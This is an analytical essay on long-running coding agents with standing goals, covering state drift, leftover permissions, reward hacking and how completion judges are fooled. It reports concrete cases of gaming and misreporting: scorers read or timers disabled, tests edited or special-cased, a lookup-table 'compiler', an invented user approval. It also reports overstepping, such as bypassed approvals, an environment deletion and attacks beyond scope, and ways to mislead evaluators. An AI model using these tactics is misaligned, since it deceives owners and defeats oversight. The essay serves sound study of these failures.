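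An agent can keep every message and still use the wrong one. The owner might start with a benchmark of 200 simultaneous customers, then an hour later change it to 500. Both numbers are in the context, and the agent has to work out which one applies. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term *state drift* for cases where an agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of the information even though the current version is available.

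Fan and colleagues looked for state drift in an existing test of questions about past conversations, using a version in which the prompt contained all the necessary evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 36 of 306 questions incorrectly, and judging models from two families agreed that 16 of those failures were state drift, which is 44% of the failures and 5% of all the questions. They treat this as an upper bound because human reviewers attributed fewer failures to drift than the judging models did. In a sample of 50 questions, letting the model reason before answering didn't help.

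To study the causes, they built 234 artificial conversations about research projects, shopping and personal finance, each spread over many sessions. A program worked out the right answer by applying every change in order. It also worked out the wrong answer that a particular shortcut would give, such as trusting whichever value the conversation mentions most often. In the checkout, the main types of error would look like this:

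- The owner changes 200 customers to 500, but the agent continues to test with 200.
- The correct number appears once, and a different number that appears ten times wins.
- The agent uses 500 customers from now on, but doesn't recalculate the number of database connections that it chose for 200.
- The agent discards a decision that the change didn't affect, such as the choice of benchmark.

The best existing method running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the current answer only 20.5% of the time. StateMem, the researchers' method, raised this to 36.3%. It stores each fact separately, marks a fact as superseded when another replaces it, and flags for rechecking anything that depended on the old fact. The conversations contain more traps than an ordinary evening's work, so the low scores don't mean that agents usually miss a change. The third error in the list is the most worrying for a long run,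 because an agent can have the new number and still rely on a calculation that used the old one.

### Users who change their minds

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, tested the same difficulty with tasks that have checkable answers, including programming, mathematics and database queries. They treat what the user wants as a set of requirements, *G*, which the user can change in three ways:

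> Add *g*: G becomes G ∪ {g}
>
> Delete *g*: G becomes G without g
>
> Replace *g* with *g′*: G becomes (G without g) ∪ {g′}

A simulated user revealed each task over several turns, sometimes replacing a value or withdrawing a requirement it had given earlier. Only the final set of requirements counts. For example, if the owner replaces "p95 below 120 ms" with "p95 below 150 ms" and later withdraws a request for a cache, the 150 ms limit applies and the cache is no longer required. The researchers kept a withdrawn requirement only if following it would have changed the grade.

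All eight models did much worse after these changes. They completely solved 58% to 64% of the 125 tasks when a single message contained the final task, but only 18% to 26% after the conversations with the most changes.

The conversations were also longer than a single message, so the researchers added a control with the same number of turns in which the user only confirmed that nothing had changed. The average score was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 in the conversations with changes, so length accounted for only about a seventh of the loss. In a separate test of one model, scores on coding tasks were among those that fell most with additional changes, while scores on function-calling tasks rose slightly.

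These figures measure the total performance loss from having to work out the final task from the conversation, not only the loss from following old instructions. In the individual failures the researchers examined, agents had often correctly left out a withdrawn requirement. A common mistake in the function-calling tasks was putting the new value in the wrong place. The simulated users also changed their minds more often than most owners would in an evening, and they never restated the final task. In another test, with one agent acting in a live environment, restating the final request at the end removed the measured loss.

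Ordinary summarising didn't solve the problem. On medium-difficulty conversations, one model scored 0.367 on its own, and 0.354 and 0.392 with two harnesses that summarised the history. Zhang and colleagues raised the score to 0.467 with StateForge, which has a model maintain a list of the current requirements and remove conclusions based on old ones. But they couldn't show that this list worked better than a recap with the same budget, so simply restating what the user now wants may work just as well.

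Giving the model the exact final requirements while keeping the old conversation raised its score to 0.549, still far below the 0.778 it reached with a single clean message. The old conversation seems to interfere even when the model has the current requirements. A user who has changed several things might therefore do better to start a new session with the complete new goal, though the agent would lose some of what it had learned.

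### Editing the standing goal

The goal commands handle a change well if the user makes it in the goal text. When the user edits a goal in Codex, the harness sends the agent a message with the new text. According to 60ke, the message states that the new objective "supersedes any previous thread goal objective" and that the agent should adjust the current turn and avoid work that served only the old objective. For example, if the user changes the target from response time to the number of failed payments, the agent should stop tuning queries, unless slow queries are also making payments fail.

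In Claude Code, a new `/goal` command replaces the active goal, and Anthropic's evaluator then checks only the new condition. OpenClaw also has a goal command. Like Codex, it doesn't let the model replace or clear a goal, so that the agent can't change the goal without the user noticing.

Because a new goal replaces the old one entirely, an owner who relaxes the target by typing `/goal Bring p95 below 150 ms` also removes the sentence about the correctness tests. A person would probably read this as an amendment, and the agent may too while the old goal is still in the conversation. But the old goal might not survive compaction, and the evaluator's condition no longer mentions the tests. It is safer to repeat every part of the old goal that still applies.

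Changing the text also doesn't undo the edits made for the old goal, though Codex's message discourages the agent from continuing that work. If the agent added a complicated cache to reach 120 ms and the owner now accepts 150 ms in exchange for simpler code, the owner has to ask the agent to remove the cache.

Telling the agent about a new target may not be enough if the goal command still contains the old one. Suppose the owner writes at 11 p.m., "150 ms is fine, I'd rather have simple code," but leaves 120 ms in the goal. Codex repeats 120 ms at every restart, along with the instruction not to redefine success around an easier task. The newer message appears once, and compaction may remove it. Repetition, which normally keeps the goal from being forgotten, would here preserve an outdated number. This is an inference from how the parts work, not a measured result, though Fan and colleagues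 include the more frequently mentioned value among the traps in their test. Editing the goal would avoid the conflict and takes only a few seconds longer than sending the message.

### Drift and leftover permissions in reported incidents

Experiments can isolate a cause, but they don't show what goes wrong when people use agents in practice. Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected 695 publicly reported failures from two databases of AI incidents. They searched 3,754 records by product name, tag and words in the title, then checked each candidate against its source reports. They developed 12 types of failure from the incidents they collected, and an incident could belong to more than one type. They also recorded whether the person took part at each step or the agent proceeded on its own. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed well.

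They found 56 incidents in which the agent's behaviour drifted over repeated interaction, but the agent was working largely on its own in only 13 of them. The clearest case of goal drift is a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to lower prices and give away goods, until it set prices to zero and the business went broke. No single discount abandoned the goal of making a profit. Because the pressure came from customers, the case is more like the stock-trading simulation than one in which an agent loses an instruction.

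Another 44 incidents involved permissions or decisions that extended beyond their original purpose. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug with access inherited from an engineer, which let it bypass the two-person approval normally required for production changes. It deleted the environment to recreate it, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. Nobody had intended the agent to have that access. In other cases, permissions lasted too long. Microsoft Copilot, for example, continued to return stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private.

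These counts don't show how common each failure is. People report dramatic failures more often than small ones, so an agent that quietly moved a fraud check would be unlikely to appear in either database. Of the 695 incidents, 453 involved systems with little autonomy, many of them chatbots. When the researchers checked 280 of the records their search had passed over, they found 23 more relevant incidents, though none needed a new category.

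Permissions can outlast their purpose in ordinary coding work too. A limit typed into the conversation may disappear at the next compaction, but a permission saved in the settings remains until somebody removes it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule that allowed shell commands, often a very broad one. Auto mode doesn't apply the broadest of these rules, but it still applies narrower ones. If the owner saved a rule on Monday that lets the agent reset the test database without asking, the agent can still do so during Thursday's overnight run, even if somebody has since copied real orders into that database.

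## Meeting the written condition without doing what was meant

An agent can have the current goal, every constraint and only the permissions the owner intended, and still not do what the owner meant. Suppose it notices that the checkout benchmark sends the same 1,000 requests every time, so it makes the service look up the answers to those requests in a stored table. The p95 latency falls to 15 ms and the correctness tests still pass. Real customers wait as long as before because their requests aren't in the table.

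*Specification gaming* means satisfying the letter of an objective in a way its author did not want. It differs from goal drift, in which the agent stops serving the goal text. This agent served the text all night, and a reviewer measuring goal retention might well give it 100%, even though it departed from the intended goal. Gaming requires a gap between the written goal and the intended one, which here is the difference between speeding up the benchmark and speeding up the shop. The gap alone doesn't produce gaming, since another agent could read the same two sentences and speed up the database.

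Many researchers call this behaviour *reward hacking*, after the numerical reward a model receives in training. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the evaluation group METR, points out that a model receives no such reward for its score on METR's tests. If it games the tests anyway, that is evidence of what it learned in training.

The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. In a well-known example from 2016, an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there instead of finishing the race. As METR notes, it had no general knowledge of boats or races, so it couldn't have known that its designers wanted something else. A current coding agent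 can usually tell when meeting the written condition isn't what the user meant.

### Three ways to pass the checkout benchmark

The stored answers are only one way to satisfy the owner's two sentences without helping a customer:

| What the agent does | Why the p95 falls | What the owner still has | Constraint that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stores the answers to the benchmark's requests | The benchmark repeats the same requests | Customers who wait as long as before | Treat benchmark requests like any others, and use new ones for the final measurement |
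| It replies immediately and leaves the total to a second request | The benchmark times only the first reply | A page that appears quickly without a total | Time everything from the customer's click to the confirmed payment |
| It cuts the benchmark from 200 simultaneous customers to 20 | A service with little to do is faster | Slow payments on busy evenings | Don't change the benchmark, its settings or the tests |

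The owner can enforce the ban on changing the benchmark by making its files read-only. *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver* (Kenny, 2026) describes a stricter system for a software project. The agent may change ordinary code freely, but for some other files it may only propose changes to a person. The files that define the measurement are frozen. Kenny also forbids the agent to change a feature and its measurement in the same round, because it would then be grading its own repair.

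Read-only files don't prevent the other two tricks, which leave the benchmark untouched. Constraints against those tricks are easy to write once somebody has thought of them. Even with all three constraints, the service could answer slow requests with a quick "please try again later" if the benchmark counts that as a finished request.

### Faked speed in METR's tests

Agents have used similar tricks in tests. In one of METR's tasks, o3, then a recent OpenAI model, had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software calculated the correct answer first, then compared the program's output with it. o3's program searched the scoring software for that answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish. The program therefore appeared correct and almost infinitely fast without calculating anything.

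o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, METR's broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it did so more than 43 times as often, or in roughly 30% of runs, and on one of those tasks it did so every time. METR suggests that o3 may have gamed RE-Bench more because it could read the whole scoring function there, although the tasks were also harder. People attempted the same tasks with a cash incentive for high scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

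As in RE-Bench, an agent working on the checkout has to read and run the benchmark to do its job, so it sees exactly what the benchmark measures.

### Tests that contradict the specification

Telling gaming from a clever optimisation often takes a careful reading of the code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this difficulty by changing the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. In one task, the right answer for a certain input was 2, but the changed test required 3. An agent could pass only by violating the specification, so its pass rate was its cheating rate. The instructions forbade changing the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it found a faulty one.

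GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the tasks built from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source projects, when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54% when the researchers had added a test that contradicted an existing one. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Larger projects seem to give the model more opportunities to cheat, or more reasons to give up on solving the task honestly.

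The Claude models mostly edited the tests, which making the test files read-only would prevent. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. They wrote code that recognised the test's input, or that changed its answer based on how many times the test had called a function. Sometimes they redefined equality so that every comparison returned true. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

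### How a standing goal adds pressure

Part of this experiment resembles a standing goal, because the agents could submit up to ten times and learned after each failure which tests had failed. Averaged over all models, this feedback raised the pass rate on solvable SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. The increase is small, but an agent working toward a goal overnight may be rejected far more than ten times, and in Claude Code each rejection comes with a reason. Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether cheating keeps rising with further attempts.

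Letting the agents report a faulty task to a human and end the run made a much larger difference. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

The goal commands let the agent stop without meeting the goal, but they make stopping harder. Codex has a three-turn rule for blocked goals, and in Claude Code the agent has to convince the evaluator. If the checkout can't get below 120 ms without a new database, the agent has to keep failing for a while or find a trick that meets the target. OpenAI's continuation prompt also includes an instruction not to redefine success, which should reduce gaming, but nobody has measured the combined effect.

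Putting a number in the goal also steers the agent towards that number, as engineers at Trail of Bits saw when their zlib goal mentioned coverage. Kenny writes that a loop "will optimize whatever measure it can reach". Exploiting the scoring can also take much less work than doing the task. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take many hours, attempts to do this used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task.

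### What current models do

The latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic do better than their predecessors in most of the developers' own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company gave agents some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted an easier but unauthorised way to get the answer nearby. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, although it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs and so had much to gain from the shortcut. In another test, the agents ran into a barrier such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%.

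OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' Codex sessions. Both models continued each conversation from the same point with simulated tool results, and a monitoring model flagged misaligned behaviour:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Minor flags, such as overclaiming success | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| Serious flags, for actions a user would strongly object to | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |

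Reward hacking was among the categories that declined, but these totals cover many other kinds of behaviour, so reward hacking alone is probably rarer than the table suggests. Each replay also covered only a single turn, so it can't show what an agent does after many failed attempts at a target.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports how often a model took answers or hidden tests from outside the task during training and was rewarded for it. In a large group of coding environments, this happened in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes and in 0.12% to 0.44% of those of earlier models. Attempts were far more common, occurring in 20% to 28% of each model's episodes in the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent earlier models. Mythos 5.1 was at the low end of that range.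 Anthropic cautions that whether such an attempt is bad depends heavily on the context.

If the two measurements covered the same episodes, only about one in 300 of Mythos 5.1's attempts would have succeeded. A company that trains models has good reason to guard its tests, but the shop's benchmark is an ordinary file in the project, so the rate of attempts may be more relevant to the owner than the rate of successes.

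Working outside Anthropic, peralice (2026) tested the newest Claude model, Claude Fable 5.2, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. On HoneyBench, an unfinished benchmark with planted shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 30%. Fable 5.2 behaved worse on an ordinary task that asked it to speed up a program. After peralice set a target that was hard to reach, it moved an unusual amount of work outside the timed function and tailored its optimisations to the test data. In the checkout example, that would mean leaving the total to an untimed second request and tuning the service to the benchmark's baskets.

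The rates may also be low partly because the models can recognise a test. In one environment with a planted shortcut, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same sentence, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

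In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own analysis, a judging model concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Until somebody estimates that effect, a low rate of gaming the written condition in an obvious test is weak evidence about an overnight run on a real shop.

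### Longer jobs, weaker tests

A long job gives an agent more time to find a weakness and more files to search. These may include expected answers left in the project, scripts that run whenever the software builds, and tools that the agent can overwrite. In *SWE-Marathon*, several attempts took more than 30 steps. The paper audited 20 tasks and found that 15 had at least one run with an attempted exploit and 10 had at least one that went further, but none of the exploits earned a reward. These are counts of tasks, so they don't show what share of runs involved an attempt.

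Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured what happens when tests are the only check on a long job. Agents built 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating system, using a specification and a set of visible tests. Each visible test covered one feature. Hidden tests then combined the same features in ways that the specification already required. The score is the difference between the two pass rates:

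> gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

For example, a checkout might pass separate tests for discount codes, gift cards and refunds, but refund the wrong amount when a customer uses both a discount code and a gift card on the same order. If it passed every visible test and 60% of the hidden ones, the gap would be 40 percentage points.

Nearly all the agents did extremely well on the visible tests, but the gap varied much more and tended to grow with the size of the program. For every tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. With Claude Code, the average gap was between 43 and 48 points for each of three outer loops, one of which was a Ralph loop. These runs used Claude Opus 4.6, and the Codex runs used GPT-5.2-Codex. More capable models had smaller gaps in the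 same study, so the gaps may be smaller today.

In the most extreme case, the task was to write a compiler. Codex used an existing compiler to work out the expected results of the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored result, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, an agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program around the agent discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests, so the search program contributed to the outcome as well as the model.

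Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. Deliberate exploits were rare in their sample. Much more often, the agent built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones for this reason, and Zhao and colleagues themselves say the agent wasn't deliberately gaming the tests. It may have been unable to do better, or may have had no reason to look further once the visible tests passed.

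Adding visible tests for combinations of features gave mixed results. The gap shrank from 35 points to 9 for the database task but grew by 25 points for the compiler. Extra tests help an agent that could do the work but hasn't noticed that it's needed. They help less when the agent can't do the work, and they give it more tests to satisfy separately. More iterations didn't reliably close the gap either.

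### Misreading, training and knowing violation

An agent might game a benchmark because it misunderstands the request, or because its training rewarded passing tests by any means. It might also know what the user wants and act against it. The last two explanations can both apply, since training can produce a habit that the agent recognises as wrong.

One way to test whether an agent misunderstood the user is to ask it. After o3 produced its plan for the graphics program, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" in ten out of ten trials. It could have been reacting to a suspicious-sounding question, but on some other tasks it reliably said that its gaming did match the user's wishes. So o3 distinguished between cases, and at least in the graphics task it could state what the user wanted. On those other tasks, it may have misread the request.

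Clearer instructions are another way to test whether an agent misunderstood, because they should fix a misunderstanding. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, and allthings.how, which covers Claude Opus 4.7, both report such a comparison for coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The UK AI Security Institute ran another comparison for OpenAI's system card. It gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises with what looked like accidental internet access and watched for attacks on outside targets.

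| Source | Model | What the prompt added | Runs with gaming or overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o3 | Don't cheat, or use the intended method | Still a majority of the 20 runs |
| Zhong and colleagues, short problems | GPT-5 | Stop and explain if a test is wrong | From 92% to 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues, real projects | GPT-5 | Similar strict guidance | From 66% to 54% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Opus 4.6 | An instruction against gaming | From 45% to 37.5% |
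| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Mythos Preview | The same | From 37.5% to 20% |
| allthings.how | Claude Opus 4.7 | The same | From 45% to 12.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | The internet is off limits | From 60 of 499 to 2 of 500 |

Every figure for the three Claude models is a multiple of 2.5%, so each could be based on as few as 40 runs. Opus 4.6's small improvement could then be a difference of three runs.

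Misreading explains part of the behaviour. Before the institute prohibited internet use, GPT-6 Astra could have taken the open connection as permission to use it. This fits OpenAI's view that misaligned behaviour in coding generally comes from eagerness to finish and reading instructions too permissively. Misreading doesn't explain why o3 kept cheating after METR told it not to, or why GPT-5 broke the specification in more than half of the real projects despite strict guidance.

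The type of instruction may also matter. General appeals had almost no effect on o3 in METR's task. In Zhong and colleagues' short problems, telling it to stop and report a faulty test lowered its cheating rate from over 85% to 33%. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the shop's owner would probably do better with "if you can't reach 120 ms without changing what we measure, stop and tell me" than with "don't cheat".

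Training has sometimes rewarded gaming. Some of the environments in which Anthropic trained Mythos 5.1 to use a computer began with a login screen but supplied no password, and the model could earn a reward by guessing common passwords. In a later test with different software, Mythos 5.1 and all the other Claude models tested tried to obtain a login in every run. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments and found that about half rewarded such tricks or made them possible.

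This shows that the opportunity existed, but it doesn't show how much of the behaviour it caused, because every model in the comparison behaved in the same way. Zhao and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Thaman (2026), where reinforcement learning after the initial training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Anthropic has removed the faulty environments from future training runs, so its next models should be a further test. The repair may be hard to complete. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in training gets harder as models advance. METR warned in 2025 that punishing the gaming a developer can detect might teach models to hide it, and Google has since seen this happen when a penalty reached a model's written reasoning.

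There is also evidence that recent models knowingly violate conditions. While monitoring its own staff's use of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model passed the check by making up a quotation in which the user gave permission. It is hard to believe that the model misread the condition, because it had to invent the words the check required. Such behaviour was rare. The model got around a restriction in less than 0.01% of monitored completions.

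The UK AI Security Institute's transcripts are more ambiguous. GPT-6 Astra frequently reasoned about what the exercise permitted, yet often went on to attack targets outside it. It asked the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after recognising them as automated. It also often suspected, correctly, that the situation was a simulation, so it might behave differently with real targets. The finding is still relevant to standing goals because Codex's continuation prompt is an automated message sent in the user role. An agent that asks whether it may change the benchmark while the user is away will get that prompt, and should not treat it as permission.

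### When the text is to blame

Some of this behaviour may be a reasonable response to a poor specification. *Claude Opus 4.5*, by thezvi, discusses a test in which that model worked as an airline's service agent. The airline's policy didn't allow changes to the cheapest tickets, but the model noticed that it could upgrade the passenger to a better cabin, which the policy allowed, and then change the flight. The test scored this as a failure. Anthropic called it "creative problem solving" but conceded that it could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The model stopped doing it when Anthropic stated in the policy that changes weren't allowed by any route.

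Many people would want a human agent to find that route for them. Performance work has similar cases. If a third of real customers buy the same five products, storing the answers for those baskets is good engineering, but using the same technique on 1,000 artificial baskets helps nobody. The agent can tell the two cases apart by asking whether the improvement would hold for a new set of requests, but only if it knows that the benchmark is a stand-in for customers, and the owner's two sentences don't mention customers.

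Researchers also have trouble deciding what counts as gaming. On one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read answers that it wrongly assumed were available. METR counted this as gaming but admits that "cheating" may be the wrong word. On another task, the model used operations that the instructions banned, and METR couldn't tell whether it was pursuing a higher score or had forgotten the rule.

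The defence works when the text leaves the choice open, as the airline's policy did before Anthropic rewrote it. It doesn't cover an agent that disables a timer or invents the user's approval, since no sensible reading of the request allows either. In cases between these, much depends on whether the agent reports what it did. o3 described its trick in the comments of its program. Fable 5.2, in some of the runs that peralice examined, claimed to have used different numbers from those in its code. If the agent working on the checkout writes that it reached 15 ms by storing the benchmark's answers, the owner can reject the change. If it writes only that the p95 is 15 ms and all tests pass, both statements are true, and the goal is marked as met.

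## Deciding that the goal has been met

In Codex, the agent that stored the benchmark's answers also decides whether a p95 of 15 ms meets the goal. In Claude Code, a separate model reads the conversation and decides. Wrongly deciding that the goal has not been met usually adds another turn, which the agent may spend polishing work that was already good enough. The opposite mistake is worse because it ends the run and leads the owner to believe the work is finished.

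### Codex's completion audit

In the prompt text that 60ke reproduces, OpenAI instructs the agent to treat completion as unproven before marking a goal complete. The agent must derive concrete requirements from the goal and check them against the current state of the project. This audit "must prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work".

For the checkout, the agent would rerun the benchmark and the correctness tests after its last edit. It could also list the changed files to confirm that it hadn't touched the benchmark. This design's main strength is that the agent has the tools to make these checks.

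The weakness is that the model that did the work also derives the requirements. Suppose a project has separate tests for payments and discounts. If the agent has assumed since 10 p.m. that "the correctness tests" means only the payment tests, it looks for evidence during the audit that those tests pass, and finds it. Likewise, an agent that accepted stored answers at 1 a.m. will probably still accept them at 4 a.m.

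OpenAI writes that Codex stops when it is "confident" that it has reached the stopping condition, but an agent's confidence is unreliable. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared estimates of success on coding tasks by GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with their actual success rates, which were between 22% and 35%. The models overestimated their chances before and after the work, and when they reviewed the result adversarially. Newer models may be better calibrated.

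One cause may be the feedback that agents get. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent worked in a company's business software and almost always reported success, even when a separate check showed the outcome was wrong. Bad code produced error messages, but a bad business decision usually produced none. In the checkout, a misspelt function name stops the program immediately, but the program keeps running if it confirms an order before checking it for fraud.

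### Claude Code's evaluator

Anthropic gives the decision to an evaluator, a model that hasn't done the work. Its verdict can be "not yet met", "met" or "impossible". Claude Code records a met goal as achieved and an impossible one as failed.

Unlike the agent, the evaluator hasn't spent the night working from one reading of the goal, so it may notice that the discount tests are missing. But it can't run tests, so Anthropic advises users to write a condition that the agent's output can demonstrate, such as a test command that finishes without an error.

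This still lets the agent choose what the evaluator sees. Response times vary from run to run, so if the p95 is typically 126 ms, the agent could write a script that runs the benchmark ten times and prints only the best result, 118 ms. The evaluator would have to study the script to notice. Compaction could also remove evidence, since an early test result may remain only as a sentence in the agent's summary.

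### Hermes Agent's judge and exit codes

Hermes Agent falls between the two designs. Its judge is a separate call to a model, as in Claude Code, but by default it uses the same model that does the work, so it may miss the same mistakes. The judge receives the goal text, a list of background processes and roughly the last 4,000 characters of the agent's final response. It can answer "done", "continue", "blocked" or "wait". Nous Research instructs it to be conservative and accept a goal as met only when the response explicitly confirms completion, which a false report would also do, or clearly contains the finished work.

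*trajectory-judge* (2026) tested how much a judge can learn from a final reply. It used 400 runs from a simulated support desk, some with a deliberately inserted fault. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, a small model that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the corresponding clean runs just as often, because their requests and replies were identical. When told to check each step, the same model caught every fault of these types and flagged none of 100 clean runs.

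Hermes Agent makes up for some of this with *quality gates*. A gate is a command that must finish with exit code 0, which signals success. Hermes runs the gates before it calls the judge. If one fails, Hermes skips the judge and sends the command's output to the agent. After repeated failures, it pauses the goal. Claude Code users can add a similar script through a Stop hook, which runs whenever the agent tries to stop.

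The owner's script could run the benchmark and both sets of tests, and return 0 only if everything passes. The agent then couldn't end the run with an old or invented result, as long as it can't edit the script. But the specification gap would remain, because the script would also return 0 for the service with stored answers, even though customers would still be waiting.

Judging by what each check has access to, they would handle four errors roughly like this:

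| What the agent did | Codex's audit | Claude Code's evaluator | Hermes Agent's judge | Exit-code script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured the p95 before its last edits | Catches it if the agent measures again | Can notice the order of events | Misses it unless the final message mentions it | Catches it |
| Ran only one of two sets of tests | May repeat the misreading | Can notice if the conversation mentions the other set | Can notice if the final message does | Catches it if the script runs both |
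| Reported the best of ten measurements | Has access to all ten, but may accept the best | Usually sees only one | Usually sees only one | Takes a new measurement |
| Stored the benchmark's answers | May accept them again | Can notice, but the condition doesn't forbid it | Rarely learns of it | Misses it |

### How small chances add up

Claude Code's evaluator and Hermes Agent's judge may examine the same goal dozens of times, and a single wrong acceptance ends the run. Suppose that at each evaluation there is a 2% chance that the agent has finished and the evaluator accepts the work, and a 1% chance that the evaluator accepts unfinished work. These numbers are invented. Call them p = 0.02 and q = 0.01. Otherwise the run continues, with probability 0.97. The chance that the run has ended falsely after n evaluations is then:

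> q / (p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)ⁿ)

After 50 evaluations, about 22% of runs (0.97⁵⁰) are still going, 26% have ended falsely, and 52% have ended with the work done. If nobody stops the remaining runs, the share of false endings approaches q / (p + q) = 0.01 / 0.03, or one run in three. Halving q lowers this to 0.005 / 0.025, or one in five.

The result depends on the ratio of q to p, so the same evaluator is less reliable on harder goals. If the agent were ten times as likely to finish at each evaluation, with p = 0.2, only one run in 21 would end falsely. If the goal were impossible, p would be zero, and about 39% of runs would end falsely within 50 evaluations unless the evaluator recognised that the goal was impossible. A limit on turns stops some runs before they can end falsely, but it also stops some that would have succeeded, so at the original p of 0.02, one in three "met" verdicts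 would still be wrong.

The calculation assumes that p and q stay the same and that each evaluation is independent of the earlier ones, but in practice feedback breaks these assumptions. If the evaluator objects that the agent hasn't run the tests since its last edit, the agent will probably run them, which raises p. The agent may also learn what kind of statement the evaluator accepts, which raises q. Errors can also repeat, since an evaluator that overlooks the discount tests once will probably overlook them again. Real runs could therefore do much better or much worse than the example. Neither Anthropic's documentation nor Nous Research's gives an error rate for its judge.

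### How accurate model judges are

Researchers have measured such errors in other settings, usually by having a model judge each finished run once. *Precision* is the share of accepted runs that succeeded, and *recall* is the share of successful runs that the judge accepts. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared the verdicts of model judges and human experts on runs by web agents, which carry out tasks in a browser. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge accepted had failed.

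Newer judges are more cautious. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as judges of web agents. Their precision was 77% to 89%, but they accepted only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. Under a standing goal, rejecting a successful run mainly adds time, because the agent can continue and submit its work again. But each new attempt also gives the judge another chance to accept a failure.

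A larger judge helps somewhat. The same paper reports the *AUROC*, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. The reported differences imply about 0.93 for Anthropic's large Opus model and 0.87 for its small Haiku model. Claude Code normally uses a Haiku model as its evaluator. Users can choose a different model, but the setting also affects some other background tasks.

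Judges do much worse when the agent claims a success it hasn't achieved. Advani (*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, 2026) asked five models to distinguish such runs from real successes in simulated customer service, where a database recorded what the agent had done. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 with any prompt, and giving them the full task specification didn't help. Three of the judges gave considerably higher completion scores to runs with confident language than to runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the outcome.

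The models were older, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their successors may be harder to mislead. But the information was available, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. The web-agent results probably look better partly because many failed web-agent runs don't end in a convincing claim of success.

Advani also found fewer false claims where someone other than the agent could check the result. A false claim of success ended 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, compared with 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated user could verify the state of the system. The comparison is only suggestive because the telecom tasks differed in other ways too.

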